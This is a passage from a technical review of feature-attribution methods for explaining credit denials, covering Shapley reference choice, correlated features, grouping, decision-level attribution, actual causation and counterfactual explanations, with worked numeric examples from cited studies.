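Restricting the reference to applicants just past the cutoff still leaves a choice of which ones to use. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much that choice matters. They simulated credit-bureau records from three hidden traits: financial stress, credit maturity and the tendency to seek new credit. These traits generated six factors, which were revolving credit, late payments, file age, recent applications, installment debt and public records. The researchers used their own formula to calculate each record's log-odds of default, so they knew everyone's true risk. They ran the simulation five times with 300,000 records per run. In each run, they trained a boosted-tree model on 100,000 of the records and set the cutoff to deny the riskiest 20 percent.

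In each replicate, the researchers explained 400 denials. They compared each denied applicant with 50 references from a passing band, made up of approved applicants who scored within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff. The band contained between 2,199 and 2,564 people. The researchers chose the 50 either at random or by taking those most similar to the denied applicant, counting two records as similar if they ended up in the same leaf in many of the model's trees. They then averaged each factor's contribution over the 50.

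Replacing random comparison applicants with similar ones changed the top feature for 32 percent of the denials. The overall shares changed much less. Late payments ranked first for 57 percent of denials with random comparison applicants and 51 percent with similar ones, while revolving credit ranked first for 26 and 33 percent. These totals don't show most of the switching because some of it canceled out, with 11 percent of applicants going from late payments to revolving credit and 5 percent going the other way.

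In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, errors in the model changed the top feature for far fewer denials than the choice of comparison applicants did. With the same comparison applicants, attribution on the true log-odds gave the same top feature as attribution on the fitted model for 93.2 percent of denials (91.8 to 94.2 percent across the replicates). Refitting the model with two other software libraries left the top feature unchanged for 94 to 97 percent. The fitted model was a good one, though, and the two effects might be closer in size for a poor model.

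Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Everyone in the passing band has nearly the same score, so the gap between the applicant's score and the references' scores is about equally large whichever 50 people the lender picks. If the references resemble the applicant in late payments, late payments explain less of the gap and other features must explain more. For about 45 applicants per replicate, the top feature changed from late payments to revolving credit. These applicants averaged 1.22 accounts at least 30 days late, compared with 0.61 for their random references and 1.02 for their similar ones. Their utilization averaged 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the random references and 38 percent for the similar ones.

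Sudjianto and Burakov work through one of these applicants, whom they chose because the change was the largest of its kind. Most changes were smaller.

| | Applicant | Random references (mean) | Similar references (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30+ days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Accounts 90+ days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Revolving credit limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
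| Age of oldest account | 294 months | 81 months | 181 months |
| **Contribution of late payments** | | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| **Contribution of revolving credit** | | −0.07 | **1.14** |
| Contribution of file age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Contribution of the other three factors | | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap (rounded separately) | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

On average, the random references used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so revolving credit explained almost none of the gap. Late payments contributed more than the whole gap, and factors on which the applicant did better offset the excess. The similar references all had a late account too, but the applicant owed about twice as much on a similar limit, so revolving credit ranked first in that comparison. Both top-ranked factors, late payments and revolving credit, raise this applicant's estimated risk according to conditional weight of evidence,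 the paper's separate measure of what a factor indicates about default.

File age received 0.40 even though the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, because in the simulation's formula a young file lowers the risk of people with high utilization. The random references had much younger files, so the long history counted against the applicant. The allocation is correct for that formula, but it isn't evidence about the effect of long credit histories in real lending.

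### How close to the cutoff?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference in a denial notice should be close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the contrast should be with the standard for approval. US regulation gives some support to this view. One of its two example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, although the other uses all applicants. The notice is also supposed to help people learn where they fell short. Comparing them with an applicant far inside the approved region does this poorly, because much of the difference between the two records is irrelevant to qualifying. Shanklin and colleagues therefore prefer a reference on the denied applicant's side of the approved region.

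This is a good argument against using very favorable profiles as references, such as the one in Nair and colleagues' illustration. It helps less in choosing among references near the cutoff, because both of Sudjianto and Burakov's policies are consistent with it, yet their results differ about a third of the time.

A reference close to the cutoff can also make the ranking fragile, because small differences between such references can change which feature comes first. One of the two applicants in the illustration by Nair and colleagues was only 0.22 log-odds above the cutoff. Three inquiries in the past year had contributed 1.01 against a reference with none, and their effect in that model was close to linear, so each added about 0.34. An otherwise identical applicant with two inquiries would probably have passed, and so would one with three inquiries and a somewhat longer credit history.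 Both would be sensible references, but inquiries would rank first with the former and credit age with the latter.

Albini and colleagues at J.P. Morgan favor comparing a denied applicant with similar approved ones. They argue that a customer with new accounts and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with approved customers in a similar position than with homeowners who have long histories. They tested this on home-equity, LendingClub and wine-quality data, using the 100 nearest approved cases as references. For up to 4,000 rejections per dataset, they simulated people who change only the top-ranked features and measured how far they had to change them to reverse the decision. On all three datasets, similar references won more often than they lost against the training data, all approved cases and all cases with a good outcome label. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the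 references, because the new method also used them to choose the direction in which each person changed a feature, while its rivals used one general direction per feature for the whole dataset.

Matching also has a drawback, because it hides whatever the lender matches on. If every reference applicant has a late account, a late payment will tend to rank low even when it is the most serious entry in the file. An applicant whose late payment is a reporting error may then have no reason to check it. A broad sample of near-passing applicants would be more likely to expose the error, and a clean, favorable profile more likely still. A fixed profile is also practical, because the lender can describe it once and use it for everybody.

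Other people at the lender may need a different comparison. Albini and colleagues accept that comparing an applicant with the training data can help a model's developers. If a bank wants to know why a borrower who defaulted had received only a medium risk estimate, Woźnica and colleagues recommend comparing that borrower with other defaulters, which would make no sense in a letter to a denied applicant.

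A lender that tried several comparison applicants before writing the notice could often choose which of two accurate reasons to give, and the applicant could not tell. To prevent this, the lender would have to commit to a rule for selecting comparison applicants before seeing the rankings.

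## What happens when features are correlated

Many features in a credit record are correlated. People near their card limits often have late payments too, and a card's balance and limit determine its utilization. With correlated features, the interventional and conditional versions of the Shapley value can rank different features first for the same applicant, even with the same model and reference group.

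### Two rankings of one score

Suppose a lender's score is 3x₁ + 2x₃, with each feature measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. x₁ is utilization as one credit bureau reports it, and x₃ is the number of recent applications for credit, which in this example is unrelated to utilization. The lender also has x₂, a second bureau's utilization figure, which always equals x₁ and which the model doesn't use. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on all three features scores 5 points above average.

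In the interventional version, filling in one feature doesn't change the values assumed for the others. Utilization therefore adds 3 points whenever it enters, its copy adds nothing, and recent applications add 2. In the conditional version, absent features take the values found among people who share the applicant's known values. Utilization (x₁) and its unused copy (x₂) always match, so whichever enters first adds 3 points and the other adds nothing. Each enters before the other in half of all orders, so each gets 1.5 points.

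| Feature | In the formula? | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, utilization | yes | **3** | 1.5 |
| x₂, copy of utilization | no | 0 | 1.5 |
| x₃, recent applications | yes | 2 | **2** |

The two versions rank different features first, utilization in one and recent applications in the other. The conditional version also attributes 1.5 points of the applicant's 5-point gap from the average, or 30 percent, to a field that the lender could delete without changing anyone's score.

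An imperfect copy can have the same effect. If both utilization figures follow a bell curve and their correlation is ρ, people with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of ρ. The conditional share of x₂ is then 1.5ρ, and that of x₁ is 3 − 1.5ρ. Utilization no longer ranks first once the correlation exceeds two thirds.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain. Its interventional share was zero, but the conditional version gave it a substantial share and lowered the shares of the other features.

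The interventional ranking also has a weakness, since it can change even when no applicant's score does. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the lender's training software could equally have produced 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 2x₃, which gives every applicant the same score as before. The interventional shares would then be 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so recent applications would rank first, while the conditional shares would not change.

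*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a more realistic case in which two features differ by a little random noise. Many models then make almost the same predictions but divide the weight between the two features differently. The interventional shares change with the weights, while the conditional shares hardly change. A lender that retrains its model could therefore start giving applicants a different main reason even though their scores have barely changed.

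### Records that no applicant could have

The two formulas give different scores only for records in which x₁ and x₂ differ, and no applicant has such a record. The interventional version still scores these records because it combines some of the applicant's values with some of the reference's. The baseline version does the same with a single reference.

Suppose a lender treats balance, limit and utilization as three separate features. The applicant owes $9,000 on a limit of $10,000, which is 90 percent utilization, and the reference applicant owes $6,000 on a limit of $20,000, which is 30 percent. Taking each field from one record or the other gives eight possible combinations. Six of them are impossible, such as a balance of $9,000 and a limit of $20,000 with 90 percent utilization, and only the two original records are consistent. Each step in the Shapley average changes a single field,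 so every step begins or ends at an impossible record.

The model will return a number for any of these records, but its training data contained no records like them, so training did nothing to make that number sensible. Kumar and colleagues object that such numbers affect the explanation even though they have little to do with what the model learned about real people. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic records but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

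Features that no formula connects can also form impossible combinations. Suppose the applicant has missed ten monthly payments on one card, and the reference has a single card opened six months ago. A mixture of the two could have ten missed payments on an account that has had only six bills.

People who read explanations may not notice these problems. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest the version that draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. This version also breaks the correlations among the absent features, which the ordinary interventional version keeps, so it makes the problem of impossible records worse.

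### True to the model or true to the data

The two positions took shape in a debate around 2020. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should be defined with the interventional version instead, mainly because a feature the model ignores should get no share of the output. They wanted to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version, as Aas, Jullum and Løland had done in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019).

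Conditional values can be useful when correlated features act as proxies. A lender may have removed a sensitive feature, such as sex, from a model that still relies on other features closely related to it. Chen and colleagues note that conditional values can help reveal this, because they can give the removed feature a nonzero value. An interventional value for that feature would always be zero.

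Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", because avoiding impossible records creates other difficulties. The conditional version requires estimating how the absent features are distributed for every set of known ones. With 50 features there are about a quadrillion sets, and any error in the estimates carries over into the explanation. The result also depends on which features are on the list. If the lender leaves out the unused copy x₂, x₁ gets the full 3 points and ranks first again. Two auditors could therefore report different shares for the same model if only one of them included a redundant field.

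Chen and colleagues concluded that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, and they tested this in two cases. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned down a loan needs an explanation that is "true to the model", while a scientist studying the process behind the data needs one that is "true to the data".

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time from the top of each ranking. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But that result was guaranteed, because in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional share. The experiment also changed each feature alone, whereas an applicant who pays off a card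 changes the balance and the utilization together.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments have a similar limitation as evidence for which version is better. They tested both versions on linear models, using each feature's weight times its distance from the average as the correct answer. The interventional version came closer, but that formula is already the interventional answer for a linear model. The experiments do show that this version can report a known formula accurately even when features are correlated.

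For the second claim, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some of the attribution to genes the model had left out. That would help a researcher choose genes for further tests, but a denied applicant would have little use for a list of features the lender might have used and didn't.

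Later papers mostly accept this division but try to make it less strict. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also recommends interventional values for a loan applicant, but warns that they rely on unrealistic records. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates faults in both versions and suggests using causal knowledge instead.

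*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) had already introduced one such method. It accounts for the possibility that changing one feature may change another, and it separates a feature's direct effect on the score from its effect through other features. For example, if someone runs up a card balance, utilization rises, and the method could attribute part of the resulting increase in the score to the balance. This requires a diagram of which features affect which. The diagram is obvious for balance and utilization, but not for utilization and late payments, since either can lead to the other and a lost job can lead to both.

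The case for the interventional version is stronger when explaining a denial. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, US rules require the stated reasons to relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the conditional version can rank an unused field first. But a lender using the interventional version still has to deal with the impossible records and with attribution being split between correlated features.

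### A simulation by Bank of England staff

*Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, June 2026) reports a simulation of how strongly correlation between features disturbs their rankings. Cickovic and Serafino work at the Bank of England and published the results on its staff blog, which presents the authors' own views.

They generated two kinds of dataset, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one kind and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a smaller number of stronger relationships. The target was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise. On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. They ranked the features using SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the rankings with the true weights. They repeated the whole procedure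 500 times.

The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was close to 1 for every method when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and model, and some runs were below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight ranked high.

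Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods become unreliable under realistic conditions. That is fair when a ranking is used to find out what drives the outcome. The results are harder to interpret for a denied applicant who wants to know what drove the model's decision, because the test compared rankings with the formula that generated the data, not the formula the model learned.

Suppose the true formula is 3x₁ + 2x₃, and a random forest splits on x₁ half the time and on its near copy x₂ the other half. An accurate explanation of the forest would give x₁ and x₂ about 1.5 each and rank x₃ first. The test would count this as a failure of the explanation, even though it matches the model. To separate errors in the explanation from errors in the model, one would have to compare each ranking with the fitted model's behavior, for example with the linear regression's fitted weights.

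The simulation also provides little evidence about individual decisions. Two of the four methods, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, are global and can't explain why a lender denied a particular person. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces a model's accuracy. SHAP and LIME can explain individual decisions, but the true weights are the same for everybody, whereas the correct interventional ranking for an applicant also depends on how far that person's values are from the reference.

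Agreement over the whole list also does not measure how often the top feature is right. If a method swaps the first two of ten features and ranks the rest correctly, the rank correlation is 0.99, but the top feature is wrong. If it ranks the first correctly and reverses the other nine, the rank correlation is −0.45.

### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features and reporting explanations for the groups, although their simulation ranked only individual features. Nair and colleagues' procedure for denials, described earlier, does this by switching all the features in a factor together.

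In the first example, grouping removes the disagreement. If x₁ and x₂ form one factor, both the interventional and the conditional versions give that factor 3 points and recent applications 2. The formula that divides the weight between the two bureaus' figures gives the same result. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that whenever the groups are independent of each other, the two versions give each group the same value, however strongly the features within a group depend on each other. Putting balance, limit and utilization in one group also eliminates the records in which those three fields contradict each other.

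A lender might try to save work by computing a share for every feature and adding up the shares within each factor. This doesn't always give the same answer, as Nair and colleagues' figures showed. Suppose a model adds 0.8 for late payments, 1.0 for high utilization and another 1.2 if an applicant has both. Two fields record the same utilization, and in the conditional version either one alone reveals it.

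| | Late payments | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of separate features, then added | **1.6** | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Share of each factor as a single player | 1.4 | **1.6** |

With two factors, each is credited with half of the joint 1.2, or 0.6. When the two utilization fields are treated as separate features, late payments come after at least one of them in two thirds of all orders and are credited with the whole 1.2 in those orders. Their average credit therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which is enough to change the top factor. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas for a redundant copy of a feature.

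Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that the two calculations agree if the model adds up separate contributions from each group and the groups are independent. They say these conditions are rarely met in practice. In their simulations with linear models of ten features, the results differed more as the correlation between features increased. But even with a correlation of 0.87 within groups, the results stayed close as long as the correlation between groups was small. They see no reason to prefer the sum, which also takes longer to compute. Treating 50 features as five groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than ten trillion.

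How a lender groups the features therefore matters. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping them by meaning or by statistical dependence, and say there is no gold standard. Grouping by meaning is easier to explain to an applicant, but grouping by dependence does more to make the two versions agree. Ordinary correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, though. Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this with seven simulated features in three independent groups. A measure based on shared information recovered the three groups. Clustering by correlation produced six and separated two features whose values formed a circle when plotted against each other.

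No grouping of credit features is likely to produce independent factors. Financial trouble can raise utilization, cause late payments and lead people to apply for more credit at the same time. Merging everything related to it would leave one large factor, from which an applicant would learn almost nothing. Using ordinary factors, such as late payments and revolving credit, leaves some of the disagreement between the two versions and some impossible records, like the six-month-old card with ten missed payments.

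Grouping can also hide a feature that matters by itself. If an applicant's high balance adds 1.5 to a factor and a generous limit subtracts 1.4, the factor's share may be close to zero. A lender that wants to name a specific feature can use the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that divides points among the groups first and then among the features within each group. In the first example, the utilization factor would get 3 points and rank first in both versions. But within the factor, the interventional version would give all 3 points to the field in the formula, while the conditional version would still give half of them to the unused copy.

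## Interactions and cutoffs: the largest contributor and the deciding feature

A Shapley attribution divides the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the features, but the lender's decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the applicant's score falls. If an applicant is 3 points above the cutoff, correcting something that added 2.9 points lowers the score substantially but doesn't change the decision.

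In an additive model, replacing the top-ranked feature lowers the score most, so if replacing any single feature can reverse the denial, replacing that one can. This isn't guaranteed when features interact, as they did in Ines's case. Her utilization ranked first, but the only features whose replacement alone would have reversed her denial were her missed payment and her account age.

### A notice that leaves out both deciding factors

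The next two reasons on Ines's list would have been but-for features, but Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose notice can omit such features entirely. Late payments add 3 to this applicant's log-odds of default, and inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization add 4, but only when they occur together. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving history and utilization 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

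Their example has no cutoff, so we have to add one to see which factors decided the case. Suppose the reference's score is 0 and the lender denies anyone above 6. The applicant's score is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Score after correcting this factor alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 6.5 | deny |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | deny |
| Short credit history | 2 | 5.5 | approve |
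| High utilization | 2 | 5.5 | approve |

The two factors missing from the notice are but-for features, and the two listed on it are not. If the utilization entry were a reporting error, this person would have been denied the loan because of that error alone, and would have no reason from the notice to check it. The two listed factors still matter, since correcting both would bring the score down to 4, but correcting only the first would leave it half a point over the cutoff.

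Moving the cutoff can change which features are but-for features, but it doesn't change the Shapley values. With a cutoff of 6.8, late payments would become a but-for feature too. At 8, all four factors would be but-for features, and at 5, none would.

### Attributing the decision instead of the score

A top-ranked feature may have even less to do with the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a model with three yes-or-no features and the score

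A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features and denies anyone with a score of 1 or more. An applicant with all three features scores 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so the third feature ranks first. But it adds points only when the applicant also has at least one of the other two, and either of those is enough for a denial, so the lender could delete the third feature from the formula without changing any decision.

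One remedy is to attribute the decision itself. The lender counts a denial as 1 and an approval as 0, then divides the 1 among the features. In the three-feature model, the first two features get 1/2 each and the third gets 0. For the four-factor applicant, the cutoff is 6, so the lender denies anyone with a short history, high utilization and at least one of the other two problems. History and utilization get 5/12 each, and late payments and inquiries get 1/12 each, so the but-for features now rank first.

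However, these shares don't show how the features combine. Suppose one lender denies applicants who have a short history or high utilization, and another denies only those who have both. For an applicant with both problems, each feature gets a share of one half at either lender, but correcting just one problem reverses the denial only at the second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also give a formula in which a feature's share is zero although removing that feature alone would reverse the decision. The feature's effect is +1 in two of the six orders, −1 in two and 0 in two, which averages to zero.

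### When either problem is enough

The lender that denies for either problem also poses a difficulty for the but-for test. An applicant with a short history and high utilization would still be denied if only one of the two were fixed. By the but-for test, neither feature caused the denial, yet an applicant with neither problem would have been approved. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. A standard example is a person killed by two simultaneous shots, either of which would have been fatal alone.

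Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causation to deal with such cases. It concerns what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, adapt a simplified version to models that classify people. It has two steps:

1. Change some of the other features in such a way that the lender still denies the applicant. These changes are the contingency.
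2. Then change the feature in question. If the lender now approves the applicant, the feature is an actual cause of the denial.

For a but-for feature, the contingency is empty. In the overdetermined case, lowering the utilization leaves the denial in place, but then lengthening the history reverses it. Short history is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning, so is high utilization.

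Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree called responsibility. If the smallest contingency that works contains k features, the responsibility is 1/(1 + k). A but-for feature has a responsibility of 1, and each of the two problems in the overdetermined case has a responsibility of 1/2. Unlike the Shapley shares, responsibility differs between a lender that denies for either problem and one that denies only for both together. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) treats responsibility as an attribution score and notes that it can be computed without access to the model's internals.

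For the four-factor applicant, responsibility reverses the Shapley ranking. History and utilization each have a responsibility of 1, while late payments and inquiries each have 1/2. Late payments have 1/2 because they become decisive only after someone corrects the inquiries, which brings the score to 7. Responsibility counts how many features have to change and ignores by how much, so late payments and inquiries get the same value even though one added more to the score.

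Halpern later proposed a stricter definition, in which other variables may be held at their actual values but not changed. Under this definition, neither problem in the overdetermined case is a cause by itself, but the two together are. The most informative thing a lender could tell this applicant is probably that their short history and high utilization would each have been enough for a denial, and no ranking of single features can express that.

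### When the lender decides in stages

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter definition to a case where the order of the lender's checks matters. The fictional Old Boys' Club Bank checks credit only for men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she were a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had good credit, she would still have been rejected for being a woman. Neither her gender nor her credit is therefore a cause under the but-for test.

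If we look only at inputs and outputs, Alice's denial is overdetermined, because the bank approves only men with good credit. With such a man as the baseline, her gender and her credit get equal Shapley shares and equal responsibility. Yet the bank never looked at her credit, so Urbaniak and colleagues treat the result of the credit check as a separate step. Alice did not fail a check. If we hold that fact fixed, the bank approves her when we change her gender but still rejects her when we improve her credit instead, so her gender is the cause.

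The example is artificial, but many decision systems have stages. If a lender rejected an applicant under a fixed rule before running its credit model, the model's top-ranked feature would be the wrong reason to give, even if the attribution were accurate.

In a second version of the story, the bank checks the credit of 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men. It also accepts 5 percent of the men who fail the check and rejects 10 percent of the women who pass. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the feature. If Alice were a man with the same bad credit, her chance of approval would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If she had good credit instead, it would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. By this measure, her credit matters four times as much as her gender, even if the bank never checked her credit.

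Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that averages over many choices of which steps to hold fixed, and it ranks Alice's gender first. In their benchmark, an exact search for actual causes timed out at 17 variables, while the new method identified the right cause 85 percent of the time with 89 variables. The method requires a causal model of the whole process, which a lender could write for its own decision procedure because it designed it.

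### Necessity and sufficiency on credit data

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal and Tan, 2020) splits the idea of a cause into two measurable parts, necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that the prediction stays the same when the feature keeps its value and everything else varies. At the lender that denies for either problem, a short history is fully sufficient for the denial but not at all necessary. At the lender that denies only when both problems are present, it is necessary but not sufficient.

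They then tested whether the top features from LIME and SHAP had these properties. They trained models on three public datasets, two of which concern credit: German-Credit, with 20 features, and LendingClub, with eight. For each dataset, they took 200 random test cases and ranked the features. To measure necessity, they had search programs try to reverse the prediction by changing only one of the top three features. They asked for one to eight different solutions and recorded the share that the programs found. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature and let the programs change all the others.

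On German-Credit, the necessity of each of the top three features was at most 50 percent and often below 30 percent. Changing features outside the top three almost always altered the prediction. Sufficiency was close to zero. On LendingClub, the dominant feature was the loan grade, which the company assigns partly from credit scores. LIME ranked it first in 98 percent of cases and SHAP in 73 percent. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to alter the prediction when the search programs had to find only one solution, but the feature's sufficiency stayed below 20 percent with one of the two programs.

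Some of these results sound worse for LIME and SHAP than they are. German-Credit has 17 features outside the top three, so it is unsurprising that changing them together achieves more than changing one feature. Asking for eight different solutions also penalizes features with few possible values, since a feature with four categories has only three alternatives. The sufficiency test let a search program choose the most helpful combination of changes to the 19 other features, and holding a single feature fixed could almost never keep the prediction from changing. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, so the rankings contained some information about what would change the prediction.

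The necessity result on German-Credit is harder to explain away, because the programs could give the top feature any value, not just that of a reference, and still failed to reverse the prediction more than half the time. The test cases included good credit risks as well as bad ones, so the result does not show how often this happens for denials alone.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) tested sets of top features on German credit data and a collection of spam emails. It measured how far SHAP's one to nine highest-ranked features were sufficient for the prediction. Sets of the same size chosen by the paper's own method were more sufficient in every comparison. This is expected, since that method optimizes for sufficiency, but it does show that SHAP's top features are not the most sufficient sets available. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning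 interpretability* (2026) applied Kommiya Mothilal and Tan's two measures to LIME and SHAP outside lending, in models for assessing exploration prospects.

Bertossi and colleagues compared SHAP with RESP, a score based on responsibility. In their example, a bank denies Alice a loan, and a clerk finds that one earlier customer had the same record but came from Luxembourg and got the loan. Alice's place of origin is therefore a but-for feature, though hardly a useful explanation, because almost every other place of origin would also have led to a denial. To limit the effect of such far-fetched changes, RESP averages over replacement values, weighted by how common they are. If 30 percent of the values in the population would lead to approval, the feature scores 0.3. If no replacement value would lead to approval on its own, RESP searches for another feature to change first and halves the result.

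The study used a dataset of 10,459 credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a public competition. It compared the top four features under RESP and SHAP for each of the 1,020 people in the test set whom the model classified as high risk. Overlap was the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.263, which is between the 0.14 for lists that share one feature and the 0.33 for lists that share two. The number of months since the last inquiry came first most often under RESP but never under SHAP.

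The difference between causes and contributions explains only part of this gap. The researchers computed RESP as if the features were independent, but used the conditional version of SHAP, which they estimated from a test set where few records match on several features at once. They suspect this explains why the inquiry feature never came first. They also allowed RESP to change only one other feature, so it gave no explanation for 101 of the 1,020 people.

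In one of their cases, the model put an applicant's risk at 61 percent, above the limit of 50. A third ranking, based on the model's own weights, put two measures of late payment first and an outside credit score third. Raising the outside score from 61 to 81 would have reversed the decision. No change to either measure of late payment would have done so, because the weights for those measures differed little across ranges of values. The ranking reflected only what the applicant's current values added to the model's score, not what other values would have added.

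### Counterfactual explanations

Instead of ranking features, a lender can describe a similar application that it would have approved. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017. As Kommiya Mothilal and Tan summarize the method, a program searches for the record c that minimizes

loss(f(c), y) + λ · distance(c, x)

where x is the applicant's record, f the model and y the desired outcome. The first term is large as long as the model's output for c is far from an approval. The second grows with the distance between c and the actual record, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The result is a statement such as "with an income of $35,000, you would have been approved", which is true of the model and easy to check with one rerun.

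Whether a feature is decisive also depends on the exact replacement value. Kommiya Mothilal and Tan give the example of a model with two features between 0 and 1, which returns yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. When both features were 1 and the reference was the median value of 0.5, SHAP gave all of the attribution to the first feature and none to the second. Lowering x₂ to 0.5 leaves the sum at exactly 0.5, so the answer is still yes, but lowering it to 0.49 changes the answer to no. The second feature is therefore a but-for feature even though its Shapley share is zero.

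Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them are replaced, but not when only some are. The four-factor applicant has three such explanations: history alone, utilization alone, and late payments together with inquiries. Because a set can combine features, the definition also covers overdetermined denials. If an applicant has both problems at the lender that denies for either one, the only explanation is the pair.

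The weakness of counterfactual explanations is that many can be true at once. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans with 12 features and simulated a lender that denied anyone with a default probability above 23 percent. They used the feature averages as replacement values. They applied SHAP to the decision, and it ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in all four denials they examined. One applicant, who asked for $28,000, had six counterfactual explanations. One was the loan amount alone, and another was income together with the length of the credit history. A second applicant had 15, and the only explanation the two applicants shared was the loan amount.

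The model in this experiment has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so the cutoff alone can produce this variety. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues considered only loan amount and income for the second applicant, replacing either one led to approval. With a cutoff 2.5 percentage points lower, approval required replacing both. SHAP gave each feature a share of one half at both cutoffs.

These explanations depend on the replacement values as much as a Shapley value depends on its reference. A second run replaced each feature with the value expected for an otherwise similar approved applicant. This left the first applicant with one explanation instead of six, an income $32,568 lower than expected. The loan amount no longer appeared because similar applicants had asked for almost the same sum.

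A lender with 15 true explanations can pick the one that suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that even an outside auditor with full access to the procedure often could not detect this. Honest explanations already varied so much in how close, plausible and short they were that the selected ones did not stand out.

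*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactuals that identify something in the applicant's record whose absence would have changed the decision from those that name a value the record lacks, such as the $35,000 income. The first kind is more informative about the record because it identifies a problem there, while the second gives a target that a real applicant may not be able to reach.

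### The case for sharing joint effects

Despite these examples, Shapley values have advantages over ranking features by how much each replacement lowers the score. Shapley values always add up to the gap, while the reductions may not. For the four-factor applicant, the reductions are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. They add up to 13.5, although the gap is only 9.5, because the joint effect of history and utilization counts twice. If a model adds a penalty of 4 when either of two problems is present, fixing only one doesn't lower the score of someone with both, so both reductions are 0 and the penalty isn't counted. Splitting a joint effect equally also seems fair when nothing else distinguishes the two features.

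Sharing credit also avoids overrating a feature just because it pushes the score past the cutoff. Suppose a model adds 4 for a short history, high utilization or both, and 0.5 for a recent inquiry. An applicant with all three problems scores 4.5, above the cutoff of 4.2 for denial. The inquiry is the only but-for feature. A lender that named only the inquiry would correctly identify what would have reversed the decision, but the applicant wouldn't learn about two much more serious problems. The Shapley values describe this record better, with 2 each for the short history and high utilization and 0.5 for the inquiry.

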